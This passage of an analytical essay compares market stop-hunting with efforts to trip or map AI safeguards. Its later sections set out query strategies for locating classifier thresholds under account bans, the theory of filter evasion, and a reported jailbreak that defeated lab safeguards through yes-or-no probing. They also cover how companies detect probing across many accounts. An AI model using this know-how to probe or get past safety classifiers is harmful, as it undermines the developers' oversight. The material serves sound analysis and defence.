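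If this happened, prices should have overshot at the close and then come back. Zhao found that, on average, about 75% of the two shares' first-day reaction to US news had reversed by the next close. The same shares showed no such reversal before the funds existed, and neither did other Korean shares or American shares with similar funds. Zhao also estimates that the funds' feedback raised SK Hynix's annualised volatility from 100.0% to 136.7% over nine weeks. That estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the feedback, so the reversals are stronger evidence.

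The speculators in Zhao's model are each too small to move the price, and they do not collude. Together they still make the price overshoot, because the funds' orders grow as the price moves and each speculator will take only limited risk to correct it. Predation is profitable only if the funds' trades are large relative to the market that has to absorb them. When those trades are small, as with most American funds, traders who anticipate them tend to steady the price. This is consistent with the λQ term in the stop-hunting formula, where a small Q or a deep market leaves little to gain.

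### Pushing a solvent trader below the threshold

So far, the large traders in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model have had to sell for reasons outside the model. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also consider a trader who must sell if the market value of their wealth falls to a set threshold. This is a trigger rule based on a value that other people can change by trading.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose a trader owns 8 shares at 116 and owes 764, so its wealth is 164. Its lender will make it sell everything if its wealth falls to 100. The trader is solvent and under no pressure. If the other large trader, the predator, now sells 8 shares, the price drops to 108 and the first trader's wealth drops to exactly 100. The first trader has to sell, which takes the price to 100, and the predator can buy back cheaply. The predator finished selling before the victim began, so it gains the full 64.

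Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that a trader needs more wealth to survive when market participants expect more traders to fail. They call the necessary amount the survival hurdle. It rises because more failures mean more forced selling and leave fewer predators competing to buy.

As a result, the same facts can lead to very different outcomes. In one of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's examples, trader D has suffered a loss and must sell. Traders A, B and C could all survive if only D failed. But if everyone expects all four to fail, the predators sell for longer, the price falls further, and A, B and C must sell too. Either panic among the vulnerable traders or joint selling by the predators can cause this. Two predators who could not push A below its threshold separately might manage it together. Brunnermeier and Pedersen therefore see reason for predators to collude, both to cause more failures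 and to make more money from each one.

Something similar can happen to banks. *Predatory Short Selling* (Brunnermeier and Oehmke, 2013) models a bank whose creditors limit how much it may owe relative to its value. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, drive down the bank's share price. If the fall takes the bank to its limit, it has to repay debt by selling long-term assets at a discount. These sales cause a real loss in the bank's value, and the short sellers can at least break even if the discount is large enough.

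Their result depends on how close the bank is to its limit. A bank well clear of it is safe. Nearer the limit, an attack succeeds if enough short sellers expect it to, and otherwise no attack takes place. Very near the limit, forced liquidation may be the only possible outcome, and short sellers who coordinate widen the range where this is true.

### A general condition

An adversary who is considering whether to trip any trigger rule faces much the same calculation as the stop-hunter. It pays on average if

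pB > C + F

The terms are as follows:

- **p** is the chance that the push makes the rule fire.
- **B** is the benefit that the adversary gets from the forced response if the rule fires.
- **C** is the expected cost of the push, including what the adversary loses when it fails.
- **F** is the expected penalty: the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

In the stop-hunt with 400 shares' worth of extra buyers, B is 300. The push costs 50 if it works and 120 if it doesn't. If the chance of success is one half, C is 85 and pB is 150, so the expected profit is 65. An expected penalty of more than 65 would make the hunt unprofitable on average. A fine of 10,000 would be enough if the hunter had a 1% chance of paying it, because the expected penalty would be 100.

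The chance that the rule fires, p, is zero if the adversary cannot move the quantity the rule measures. It also depends on how well the adversary can guess the threshold and how far the quantity is from it. A rule that lets someone reconsider before acting is harder to exploit.

B includes only what the adversary gains, which may be much less than the victim loses. In the simple stop-hunt the two are equal, because the forced sale creates the low price at which the hunter buys. Most forced responses don't transfer the victim's loss to the adversary in this way. The eBay bidder who locked out a rival received nothing that the rival lost, but did win the auction at a lower price. Someone who simply wants to do harm can count the harm itself as the benefit, in which case B need not involve money.

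The cost of the push depends on what the rule measures. Nicolai and Risteska studied investment products that automatically sell when recent price swings have been large. An attacker can trigger the selling by pushing the price one way and then back, without holding a large position for long. This is easiest in calm markets, where a small swing raises measured volatility the most. In their main simulation, once these products held as much of an asset as normally trades in a day, a profitable attack was possible in about two-thirds of the market conditions they tried.

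An adversary can afford to fail many times if each push costs almost nothing. If success is worth 300 and each attempt costs 1, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in 300, ignoring penalties. A failed log-in costs about that little, but 500 borrowed shares cost more.

The adversary usually cannot change one term without affecting the others. A bigger push is more likely to reach the threshold, but it costs more and is easier for the authorities to notice. Working with other adversaries spreads the cost and may raise p, but the partners may then compete away much of B, as the predators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model do when they race to buy back.

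## Has deliberate stop-hunting been shown to happen?

Many traders are sure that deliberate stop-hunting happens. Osler could report "running the stops" only as market lore, because price records look much the same whether the seller was trying to trigger stops or was a pension fund that needed cash. The best evidence comes from a regulator that read traders' private messages and from a crypto exchange where anyone can look up other people's positions.

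### Trading lore

One popular version of the lore comes from Michael Huddleston, who teaches small investors under the name Inner Circle Trader and has more than two million YouTube subscribers. In this theory, stop-loss orders build up above and below the range in which a price moves during Asian trading hours. In the London morning, large institutions push the price out of that range to trigger the stops on one side and fill their own orders. The price then moves the other way during New York trading, as the institutions intended.

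*Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model* (Taylor, 2026) tested the model on Nasdaq-100 futures over 1,140 trading days from January 2022 to July 2026. The London move that is supposed to trigger the stops appeared on about 44% of days. If the theory were right, the price would usually close above the middle of the Asian range after dipping below the range, and below the middle after rising above the range. The first happened 46.9% of the time and the second 39.9%.

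The signal was correct 62% to 71% of the time when it agreed with the existing trend and 25% to 30% of the time when it went against it, so it seems to have added nothing to knowing the trend. When applied strictly, the theory's trading rules produced six trades in four and a half years, and three of them made money.

This test is rough because it seems to include many days when the price left the range and did not come back during the London session. Under the theory, those would be real moves, not stop-hunts. But even a better forecasting record would not have shown that anyone was hunting stops, because a cascade that starts by accident and then fades leaves the same pattern.

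### Currency traders' chat rooms

In November 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan, the Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS a total of about £1.1 billion over the conduct of their currency traders between 2008 and 2013. The FCA found that traders at rival banks had shared information about clients' orders in small chat-room groups and used it to try to manipulate exchange rates and trigger clients' stop-loss orders.

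The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) on HSBC explains how a bank can profit from a client's stop. A currency dealer that accepts a stop-loss order agrees to trade with the client at or around the stop rate once the market reaches it. Suppose a client wants to buy £50 million if the pound rises to $1.6050. The bank buys £50 million in the market at an average of $1.6040, and its last purchases raise the rate to $1.6050. It then sells the £50 million to the client at $1.6050 and makes $50,000.

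The stop-hunter in the earlier share example had to buy back its shares in the market, which moved the price against it. The bank avoids this because the client takes the whole position at close to a rate the bank knew in advance. But if the pound turns back at $1.6045, the client does not have to take the pounds, and the bank is left holding them after paying a high rate.

A bank can make the same profit through honest risk management, so whether this was stop-hunting again depends on the traders' purpose, which they had put in writing. One HSBC trader wrote that they were "just about to slam some stops". Another, asked by a colleague whether a client's stops were a pain, replied "nah love them … free money". The FCA quotes a UBS trader who was "just jamming a little stop here", and its *Final Notice* (2014) on Citi quotes a trader who "went for a stop".

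In all three notices, the FCA found that the traders had told other banks the size, direction and level of clients' stop-loss orders, and had traded to move the rate to those levels. This is strong evidence of intent, since the traders were writing to friends and had no reason to incriminate themselves. It is weaker evidence of what their trading achieved. The banks settled, so no court tested the findings, and the notices don't give the size or outcome of any attempt to trigger a stop. Their worked examples are about fixes, the benchmark exchange rates set at certain times each day. In those examples, Citi made $99,000, HSBC about $162,000 and UBS $513,000.

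The fines are also a poor guide to how seriously the FCA took stop-hunting. Formally, it punished the banks for failing to control their currency businesses, and the fines covered leaks of clients' identities and attempts to manipulate fixes as well as stop-hunting. The FCA did not say how much of each fine was for stop-hunting.

The traders had done this for years without being caught. HSBC began monitoring chat rooms regularly in February 2011 but did not notice the behaviour, and it had not designed its trade monitoring to look for it. A trader considering a stop-hunt at the time could reasonably have expected no penalty.

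### An hour at Barclays

The fullest account of a single hunt is in the FCA's May 2015 notice on Barclays. A client had left a stop order to buy £77 million against another currency if the rate reached 95. (The FCA published only the last two digits of the rates.) Barclays decided not to execute the order until the market had traded at 97. At 10:38 a Barclays trader told traders at three other firms about the stop and claimed to be "primed like a coiled cobra". Barclays then tried three times to trigger it.

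| Time | What Barclays bought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:46 to 10:49 | £66 million at 78 to 95, then £2 million at 95 and £3 million at 96 | The rate fell back |
| About 10:58 | £10 million at 95, with an order that allowed up to 97 | The rate fell to 85, then to 78 by about 11:09, and Barclays sold some of its pounds |
| About 11:37 | £1 million at 96 and £1 million at 97 | The rate reached 97 and Barclays executed the client's order |

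Barclays sold the client £77 million at 96.5 but still lost the equivalent of $63,845. It had bought heavily near the top of the first push, and it sold some of those pounds at lower rates after the second attempt failed. The trader complained of "algos galore at 96", meaning other firms' trading programs were selling at that rate and keeping it from rising. So even a stop-hunter who knew the stop's exact size and level and had a guaranteed buyer could lose money because of sellers it hadn't expected.

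Barclays almost certainly set off the order at 11:37. Its £1 million purchase was the only trade at 97 on the platform at the time, and the rate did not reach 97 again until about 16:00. But because the rate did return to 97, the order would probably have fired later that day without Barclays.

The client had asked for 95, and the market was already trading between 94 and 96 just before the last purchase. The Barclays trader therefore claimed to have done the client a favour by waiting and to have "held him in". The other traders did not believe it, and one replied, "u tried to carve him…and eventually succeeded".

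The FCA fined Barclays £284,432,000, a penalty that also covered fixes, leaks of client information and failings that gave traders the opportunity to move rates so that clients' currency options would not pay out.

The hunters in these cases were insiders. They knew the size and rate of their clients' stop orders because clients have to give a bank those details if they want it to watch a stop. The findings therefore establish that some dealers hunted, or tried to hunt, stops they held. They are much weaker evidence about outsiders, who have to infer where stops are, for example by guessing that they gather near round numbers.

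### ECU Group v HSBC

The notices encouraged at least one former client, ECU Group, to look again at its trades. ECU managed loans for borrowers who could switch their debt between currencies, and it used stop-loss orders to make some of the switches. According to Zietman, Osafo and colleagues, lawyers who reviewed the case, ECU accused HSBC of profiting from the misuse of its confidential information in 52 transactions between 2004 and 2006. Among other things, it alleged that HSBC's traders had used their knowledge of its stop-loss orders to push exchange rates to the levels that would trigger them.

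The Lloyd's Law Reporter notes that ECU placed large stop-loss orders on 5, 6 and 31 January 2006 and that each was triggered very shortly afterwards. ECU complained to HSBC that year, and HSBC replied that it had investigated and found nothing. ECU did not start proceedings until 2017, after the chat room scandal.

After a seven-week trial, Mrs Justice Moulder dismissed all the claims on 1 November 2021 because ECU had brought them too late. Hart and Hardy (2022) explain in *Commercial Court dismisses ECU claims against HSBC entities due to limitation* that ECU had known enough in 2006 to set out most of its case. The judge still considered whether HSBC had caused any loss, and decided that it had not, because ordinary market movements would have triggered most of the stops anyway. In five other transactions, HSBC's trading might have affected the date the stop was triggered, but she found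 no deliberate wrongdoing in those.

In *What to Make of the HSBC-ECU Outcome?*, Lambert (2021), a journalist who covers currency markets, interprets the ruling as leaving open whether HSBC hunted ECU's orders. That seems right for most of the transactions, where the judge could decide the question of loss without deciding what the traders intended, but the court did decide whether HSBC hunted the orders in five of them.

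In *The ECU Group Plc v HSBC Bank Plc* (2021), the judge remarked that none of the accused traders had given evidence, that the records of individual trades were incomplete, and that witnesses were trying to remember events from 15 years earlier. She also seriously doubted the reliability of ECU's expert. ECU cited the regulators' findings against HSBC, but those concerned a later period. Bloomberg's *HSBC Wins Case of Ex-Client Who Accused Bank of Front-Running* reports that she thought ECU had made "colourful" arguments about widespread misconduct without offering enough evidence.

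So the judgment shows how hard it is for a client to prove that traders behaved badly, but it is not good evidence that HSBC's traders behaved well between 2004 and 2006. ECU had to pay more than $11.6 million of HSBC's legal costs and did not appeal. The law firm Freshfields (2022) notes that ECU later withdrew a similar claim.

### Why prices rarely prove a hunt

Stops fire all the time without anyone hunting them. Suppose a price moves at random with no trend, and let s be the standard deviation of its change over a day, which is roughly the size of a typical daily move. The chance that the price touches a stop at distance d at some point during the day is

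2 × (1 − N(d/s))

where N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Distance to the stop | Chance that it fires within a day |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a typical daily move | 92% |
| Half a typical daily move | 62% |
| One typical daily move | 32% |
| Two typical daily moves | 5% |

A client who places a stop close to the current price and sees it fire within the hour has therefore learned very little about whether anyone hunted it. Distant stops that kept firing quickly would be more suspicious, but the client would need many of them to rule out bad luck. Real exchange rates also make large jumps more often than in this simple model.

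Whether a stop would have fired anyway also depends on the period considered. A stop at one typical daily move has a 32% chance of firing within a day and about a 65% chance within five days. The ECU judgment deals separately with stops that would not have fired on the same day. By that standard, a hunter who brings a trigger forward from 16:00 to 11:37 may have caused no loss, since the client would have traded at about the same rate a few hours later. The main harm is to clients whose stops would otherwise never have fired.

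Intent is even harder to show. Lambert thinks HSBC was probably pre-hedging, which means buying some of the currency before the stop fires to avoid buying it all at once. One of ECU's orders was to buy more than 250 million dollars against Swiss francs. If a bank waited for the stop rate before buying anything, its own buying would push the rate up and the client would get a worse rate. But buying in advance also makes the stop more likely to fire.

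ECU complained when a stop was filled nine points away from its level. It also treated a fill only two points away as a sign that HSBC had traded beforehand. Lambert thinks a client with a large stop has to accept either a worse rate or a higher chance that the stop will be triggered. If so, an honest dealer and a stop-hunter can make the same trades, and it takes evidence such as a chat message to tell them apart.

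It may also be unclear which bank to suspect. ECU often left similar orders with several banks, so any one of them could have moved the rate far enough to trigger the stops at all of them. ECU also chose its trades from price charts available to the whole market. Lambert says that rumours of stop levels often spread through the market and led banks that did not hold the order to attack them.

ECU once tried to catch HSBC by giving several banks a stop order to trade Canadian dollars against yen. The order took effect immediately at the other banks but only from a later time at HSBC, and the stop fired within five minutes of that time. This looks bad for HSBC, but it happened only once, and the other banks also knew about the order. ECU would have had much better evidence if it had repeated the test 50 times with random start times and checked whether its stops fired unusually often just after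 HSBC's orders became valid.

Even complete records would not always identify a culprit. In Zhao's model, the speculators who trade ahead of leveraged funds cause harm only together, so an investigator who examined any one speculator's holdings would find no manipulation.

### Outsiders who can see the trigger

On Hyperliquid, outsiders can learn where a trigger is from public data, without needing a client or a friend in a chat room. Hyperliquid is a crypto exchange that runs on a public network of computers. Its main business is perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. According to *Public Trader Identity* (2026), the exchange's trades, positions and standing offers are all public, and it averaged $6.6 billion a day in perpetual futures trading in July 2026.

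Many of the exchange's customers trade with borrowed money. Each of their positions has a liquidation level, the price at which the exchange closes the position automatically. Other traders who can see the position can often estimate that level.

In March 2025 a trader on the exchange Hyperliquid bet on a fall in Bitcoin with a position worth $423 million, as Hoang (2025) describes in *Whale's $420 Million Bitcoin Short Sparks Public 'Hunt' on Hyperliquid*. The position was 40 times the trader's collateral, so a rise of about 2.5% would have wiped that collateral out. Liquidating the position would have required the exchange to buy a very large amount of Bitcoin contracts, which would have raised the price further. A trader known as CBB publicly called on others to push the price up.

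The Daily Hodl (2025), citing the analytics firm Lookonchain, reports that the group had driven Bitcoin above $84,690 within an hour. The target then added $5 million of collateral. That raises the liquidation price by roughly $925 for a position of 5,406 bitcoins, the size Lookonchain gave shortly afterwards. The hunt failed, and the target went on to increase the bet and was later closing it in stages, with an unrealised profit of $4.4 million.

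The hunters' intent is clear because they advertised it. Whether they moved the price is less certain, since Bitcoin trades in huge amounts on many exchanges and could easily have risen that hour for other reasons. Unlike the Barclays client, the target could see the hunters coming and move its own trigger. Hoang adds that analysts suspected the target of trading on a second exchange at the same time. If it was betting on a rise there, a successful hunt would have hurt it less than the hunters expected.

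A more successful episode took place on the exchange Hyperliquid on 26 August 2025, in futures on XPL, the token of a blockchain called Plasma that had not yet launched. The Defiant's *Whale Trades on Hyperliquid Wipe Out XPL Order Book Triggering Mass Liquidations* reports that one wallet deposited $16 million and that a group of large wallets then bought until they had cleared the order book. DL News' *Hyperliquid whale's $15m XPL token trade lays bare platform's vulnerabilities once more* reports that the price rose from about $0.60 to $1.80 within minutes. On Binance, a much larger exchange, the price was $0.55, according to the crypto news site ForkLog.

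The price reached the liquidation levels of traders who had bet on a fall in XPL. Closing their positions meant buying contracts, which would have pushed the price higher and given the owners of the large wallets someone to sell to. Many of these traders had bought XPL tokens in a public sale in July and were using the futures to protect against a fall. They lost on the futures and gained nothing on their tokens, because the price had not risen elsewhere.

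CryptoSlate's *Hyperliquid faces whale manipulation claims as HYPE reaches new all-time high* cites an estimate by the analytics firm SpotOnChain that the main wallet made more than $15 million and three others made between $9 million and $13 million each. ForkLog reports that the four made over $46 million in total, but it reports only about $17 million in liquidations. In a futures market one trader's gain is another's loss, so either many people lost money without being liquidated or some of these figures are wrong. The figures are best read as rough estimates.

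Nobody has produced messages like those from the London chat rooms. Ryan Galvankar, who founded an options trading service on Hyperliquid, told DL News that it was price manipulation, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason to pay up to $1.80 for something priced at $0.55 elsewhere. But we can't tell from the trades alone whether the buyers were aiming at particular liquidation levels or just cornering a very small market. Nor can we tell whether the four wallets had different owners or, if they did, whether those owners were working together.

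The size of the market probably explains much of the difference between the two episodes. A deposit of $16 million is small compared with Bitcoin trading, but it had a large effect in a new contract with few standing offers. The price of XPL futures could also rise to three times the level on other exchanges, so whoever controlled the wallets only had to move the price on one exchange.

A hunter may be able to remove most of the remaining risk on some crypto lending platforms. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) models a trader who sells a coin that borrowers have used as collateral, which lowers its price until the platform liquidates their loans. The trader then buys the coin back at a lower price. This all happens in one block, a batch of transactions that the network processes together. The trader controls the order of the transactions and can calculate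 the prices beforehand, so no other buyer can interrupt the fall in price. The first sale still has to be large enough to trigger the liquidations. The result is theoretical, and the paper does not document an actual attack.

Visible trades do not always attract predatory traders, though. The exchange Hyperliquid lets traders announce a large order, which it then carries out in small pieces at regular intervals. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compared 465,000 of these orders with 4.3 million large orders that traders had split up without announcing them. The announced orders moved the price by about 0.1 percentage points less, and there was little to no sign that other traders had bought or sold ahead of them. One explanation is that people are more willing to trade with someone who announces an order, because announcing it suggests they have no secret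 information.

However, these traders chose to announce their orders, and they may have done so only when it was safe. A pre-announced order will also go ahead whether or not someone pushes the price. A liquidation level is public even if its owner would prefer to hide it, and a hunter can trigger the trade by pushing the price to that level. The finding is a good reason to doubt that every visible position gets hunted, but it does not show that liquidation levels are safe.

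### The cases compared

| Case | Who knew the level, and how | What the hunters gained | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, one order between 2008 and 2013 | Barclays held the client's order and told three other firms | A loss of $63,845 | Very firm: timed trades and messages, in a settled regulatory case |
| HSBC, Citi and UBS, 2008 to 2013 | Each bank held its clients' orders and told other banks | Not stated for stop-loss orders | Firm on intent, with little detail about individual attempts |
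| ECU Group's orders at HSBC, 2004 to 2006 | HSBC and other banks held similar orders, and charts may have revealed the levels | No wrongful gain established | Weak: incomplete records, and a court that found no loss |
| Bitcoin position on Hyperliquid, March 2025 | Anyone could estimate it from public positions | Unknown, and the target escaped | Firm on intent, weaker on whether the group moved the price |
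| XPL on Hyperliquid, August 2025 | Anyone could estimate it from public positions | Over $46 million for four wallets, by one estimate | Fairly firm on the price jump and the liquidations, but intent is an inference |

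## Can an outsider find out where an AI safeguard will trigger?

Barclays knew its client's stop level because the client had disclosed it, while stop-hunters on the exchange Hyperliquid could use public data. An outsider might learn where an AI safeguard triggers from a threshold the company publishes, the safeguard model itself if it is public, the safeguard's answers, or an insider.

### Published thresholds, public models and insiders

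Anthropic publishes its rate limits. An organisation may send the Fable 5 models 4,000, 10,000 or 13,000 requests a minute, depending on its tier. Each response shows the customer how many requests remain and when the full allowance will return.

The closest market counterpart to a published rate limit is a leveraged fund that promises to double a share's daily return. Anyone can calculate how much the fund will have to trade at the close, because the share price is public as well as the promise. Someone who wants to exhaust another company's rate limit can read Anthropic's table but may not know the company's tier or how much of its allowance it is already using. With a limit of 4,000 requests, the attack might take 50 extra requests or 3,900. New organisations may also start with limits below those in the table.

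Companies are vaguer about other rules. OpenAI can return an error to a customer whose traffic grows too quickly, even if the traffic is within the published limits. It suggests that customers sending a million input tokens a minute increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, but the exact trigger varies with the model and traffic conditions. OpenAI doesn't give the thresholds for its cybersecurity suspensions either. Its *Our commitment to community safety* lists kinds of conduct that its usage policies prohibit, including attempts to circumvent safeguards, but customers don't know how much of this conduct leads to suspension.

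Some safeguard models are available for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with reasoning. Someone who downloads one can test it as often as they like without the company they are interested in seeing the tests. Similarly, a stop-hunter can estimate a liquidation level from public positions without making a trade.

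Having the model is not enough to predict when a particular company's safeguard will trigger, because each developer writes its own policy and decides what to do with the model's verdicts. OpenAI uses an internal model related to the public ones. The two were about equally accurate on one of OpenAI's test sets, but they could still make different mistakes. This matters to anyone who wants to trip a safeguard with harmless content, because they need content that the target safeguard wrongly flags.

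Zhang and colleagues distinguish attackers who have a safeguard's parameters from those who can only send it queries. An attacker with the parameters can calculate which changes to a text would affect the verdict instead of relying on trial and error.

Insiders gave away stop levels in the London chat rooms. The people who know most about an AI company's safeguards are its staff and the outside experts who test them. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the US and British governments' AI testing bodies each evaluated several versions of its classifiers before release so that Anthropic could fix any weaknesses they found. An insider's knowledge becomes less useful as the company fixes those weaknesses, whereas a client's stop usually stays where it is until it fires or the client moves it.

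### Learning a threshold from yes-or-no answers

Suppose a rule fires whenever some quantity reaches a fixed threshold. The threshold may be any whole number from 1 to 100, or it may be above 100. An outsider can set the quantity to any level up to 100 and see whether the rule fires.

If triggering the rule has no consequences, the outsider should start near the middle and halve the remaining range each time. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough for the 101 possibilities here, because they can distinguish 2⁷ = 128, while six can distinguish only 64.

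If the company closes the outsider's account the second time the rule fires, halving is too risky, because the rule might fire on the first two tries and leave a wide range untested. The best plan is to start at 14. If the rule fires, the outsider goes back to 1 and climbs one level at a time, which takes up to 13 more tries. If it doesn't fire, the outsider tries 27, then 39, and so on, with each step one level smaller than the last. This plan never takes more than 14 tries in total.

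If the account closes the first time the rule fires, the outsider has to start at 1 and climb, which can take 100 tries.

In general, n tries with at most t trips can distinguish

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,t)

possibilities, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tries fire the rule. The table gives the number of tries needed in the worst case.

| The account closes at | 100 levels | 1,000 levels |
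|---|---|---|
| The first trip | 100 | 1,000 |
| The second trip | 14 | 45 |
| The third trip | 9 | 19 |
| The fifth trip | 7 | 11 |
| Never | 7 | 10 |

Penalizing each trip therefore slows learning, but most of the benefit is lost if the company tolerates even two or three trips. Closing accounts at the first trip would be hard on honest customers. If a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a hundred, a customer who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once.

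The limit also applies to a person only if the company can recognise them across accounts. If each account is closed the first time it trips the safeguard, an adversary with seven accounts can trip it seven times, and so again needs only seven tries to find where it triggers.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises research on attacking classifiers for often assuming that a flagged query is no worse for the attacker than an unflagged one. In practice, a flagged query may lead to rate limits, block lists or human review. Some researchers had designed attacks that needed only a few hundred flagged queries, but the paper argues that this is still more than enough to alert a defender.

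A stop-loss order triggers only once, so a trader who finds its exact level by pushing the price there has already triggered it. An AI classifier can trigger many times without its threshold changing, which lets an outsider keep testing it to find where that threshold is.

### What queries reveal about a classifier

A market price is a single number that everyone can see, whereas an outsider who sends text to a classifier controls the words but not the score. If a rule depended on ten quantities with 100 levels each, the threshold for the tenth could differ for every combination of the other nine, and the outsider would have 100⁹, or a billion billion, thresholds to find.

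An adversary may not need to learn everything about a filter to get past it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer whose ideal message is blocked and who wants an unblocked message that differs from it as little as possible. They asked how many queries the spammer would need to find one, and called the problem manageable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features the filter examines.

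They concentrated on linear classifiers, which give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weights and flag the message if

w · x > T

Here x is the list of the message's features, w is the list of their weights, and T is the threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, an adversary can estimate all the weights as accurately as it likes with a manageable number of queries.

Words are harder because a word is either in the message or not. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But if all changes are equally bad for the spammer, he can use a manageable number of queries to find an unblocked message with at most twice as many changes as necessary, without understanding most of the filter.

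Some classifiers are harder to map. For example, if a filter blocked everything except two messages, someone who knew one of them could find the other only by luck or an enormous search.

Lowd and Meek tried their method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries was between 9,000 and 261,000, depending on the filter and on which words the adversary could change, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the method failed to find even one feature that mattered. Lowd and Meek expected an adversary who knew something about spam to need far fewer queries. But their simulated adversary could send unlimited queries without losing its account.

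All this concerns staying below the threshold. For tripping it, the most relevant part of the paper is the assumption that the adversary already has one message the filter flags. Lowd and Meek say this is not much to ask in most settings, and someone who only wants to make the filter fire needs little else. The exact level matters to a stop-hunter, who pays for every cent of price movement, but a blatantly dangerous request is no harder to write than a borderline one. An adversary needs finer knowledge only if the content that trips the classifier also has to look harmless, for example to the customer whose files contain it.

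*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) later extended the theory to classifiers for which either the flagged or the unflagged cases form a region without dents or holes. The number of queries needed to map the whole boundary of such a region can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find one nearly optimal unflagged case does not.

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an adversary can efficiently learn a close copy from its decisions. The copy may be imperfect if the defender switches at random between different classifiers.

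However, they measure a copy by how often it agrees with the original on typical cases, which rarely include dangerous requests. In the invented service with 100,000 requests a day, the classifier blocks 180 at a cut-off of 0.80. A copy that never blocked anything would agree with it 99.8% of the time but would be useless for finding the boundary. Under the theorem, an adversary can require a much closer match, but that takes more data.

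*Adversarial Learning* (2017), a review with the same title as Lowd and Meek's paper, discusses a later method for copying commercial classifiers that takes perhaps ten thousand queries or more, and might take orders of magnitude more for large neural networks. The review argues that a company should easily spot these queries, even if the attacker spreads them over many accounts with ten queries each, because they are random and look nothing like a normal customer's.

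### Layers, context and updates

The safeguards around current AI models are harder to map than a single spam filter. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a classifier that reads the internal activity of Reflection AI's Beam model as it processes a conversation. The classifier has only about 350,000 parameters, but it produces a new score at every token, and each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. The same sentence could therefore trigger it in one conversation and not in another.

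Alfano and colleagues also report that they set the cut-off so that the classifier would flag at most 5% of a collection of difficult but harmless sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their tests. An outsider can use these figures to estimate how often the classifier makes mistakes, but not to predict which requests will trigger it.

Most large developers also use several safeguards at once, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. If the second classifier clears a request, the user has no direct sign that the first one fired. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology and self-harm, and sometimes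 runs the slower review in the background to avoid delaying the answer.

Gemini has both filters that app developers can adjust and built-in protections that nobody outside Google can turn off, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. Someone who sees only that a request failed may not know which safeguard stopped it.

These complications make the answers noisy to the outsider. Suppose that in the example with 100 levels, each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong. All seven answers would then be right only 48% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 82%, but it takes 21 tries and triples the number of times the safeguard trips.

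The threshold may also move while the outsider is looking for it. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge of a frequently retrained filter would still be useful the next day, and left the question open. OpenAI says it can change the policy its internal reviewing model applies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them later. Anyone who had mapped Anthropic's biology classifier before the August 2026 update would have had to redo much of the work.

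An outsider can still learn where a safeguard will trigger. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that yes-or-no answers leaked enough information about the boundary to defeat safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, after about 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they write that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts.

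### Detecting probing across accounts

UK AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately. It says Anthropic and OpenAI have both introduced measures against its particular attack.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public account of detection across accounts. In it, the company accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, allegedly to train their own models on the answers rather than to find out where a safeguard would trigger. The detection problem is similar, though, because many of the requests looked innocent on their own.

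Anthropic linked accounts through signs such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical data attached to the requests. It says it has also built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. A few weeks earlier, Google had reported disrupting attempts to copy its models (The Hacker News, 2026).

The campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, so if the 2017 review meant that companies would stop such activity early, it was too optimistic. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But when Anthropic banned an account, another took its place, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated customers' requests. Closing accounts limits how often outsiders can trigger a safeguard only if replacement accounts are hard to get. Anthropic says it has tightened its checks on the types of account most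 often abused, such as those for education and security research.

Updating the target may not delay a determined adversary for long either. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying a new model's answers is probably easier than relearning a safeguard's boundary, because copying doesn't depend on what the adversary knew about the old model.

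A developer can also look for signs that someone has already learned the boundary. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes running a second classifier alongside the one that makes the decisions. The developer measures how often the two disagree on harmless traffic and sets an alarm to go off if they persistently disagree more often than that. The second classifier may still flag content that an attacker has tuned to get past the first, provided the attacker has not tuned it against both. The alarm would not catch someone who triggers the first classifier with blatantly dangerous content, because both classifiers would flag it.

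## What can an adversary gain by making an AI safeguard fire?

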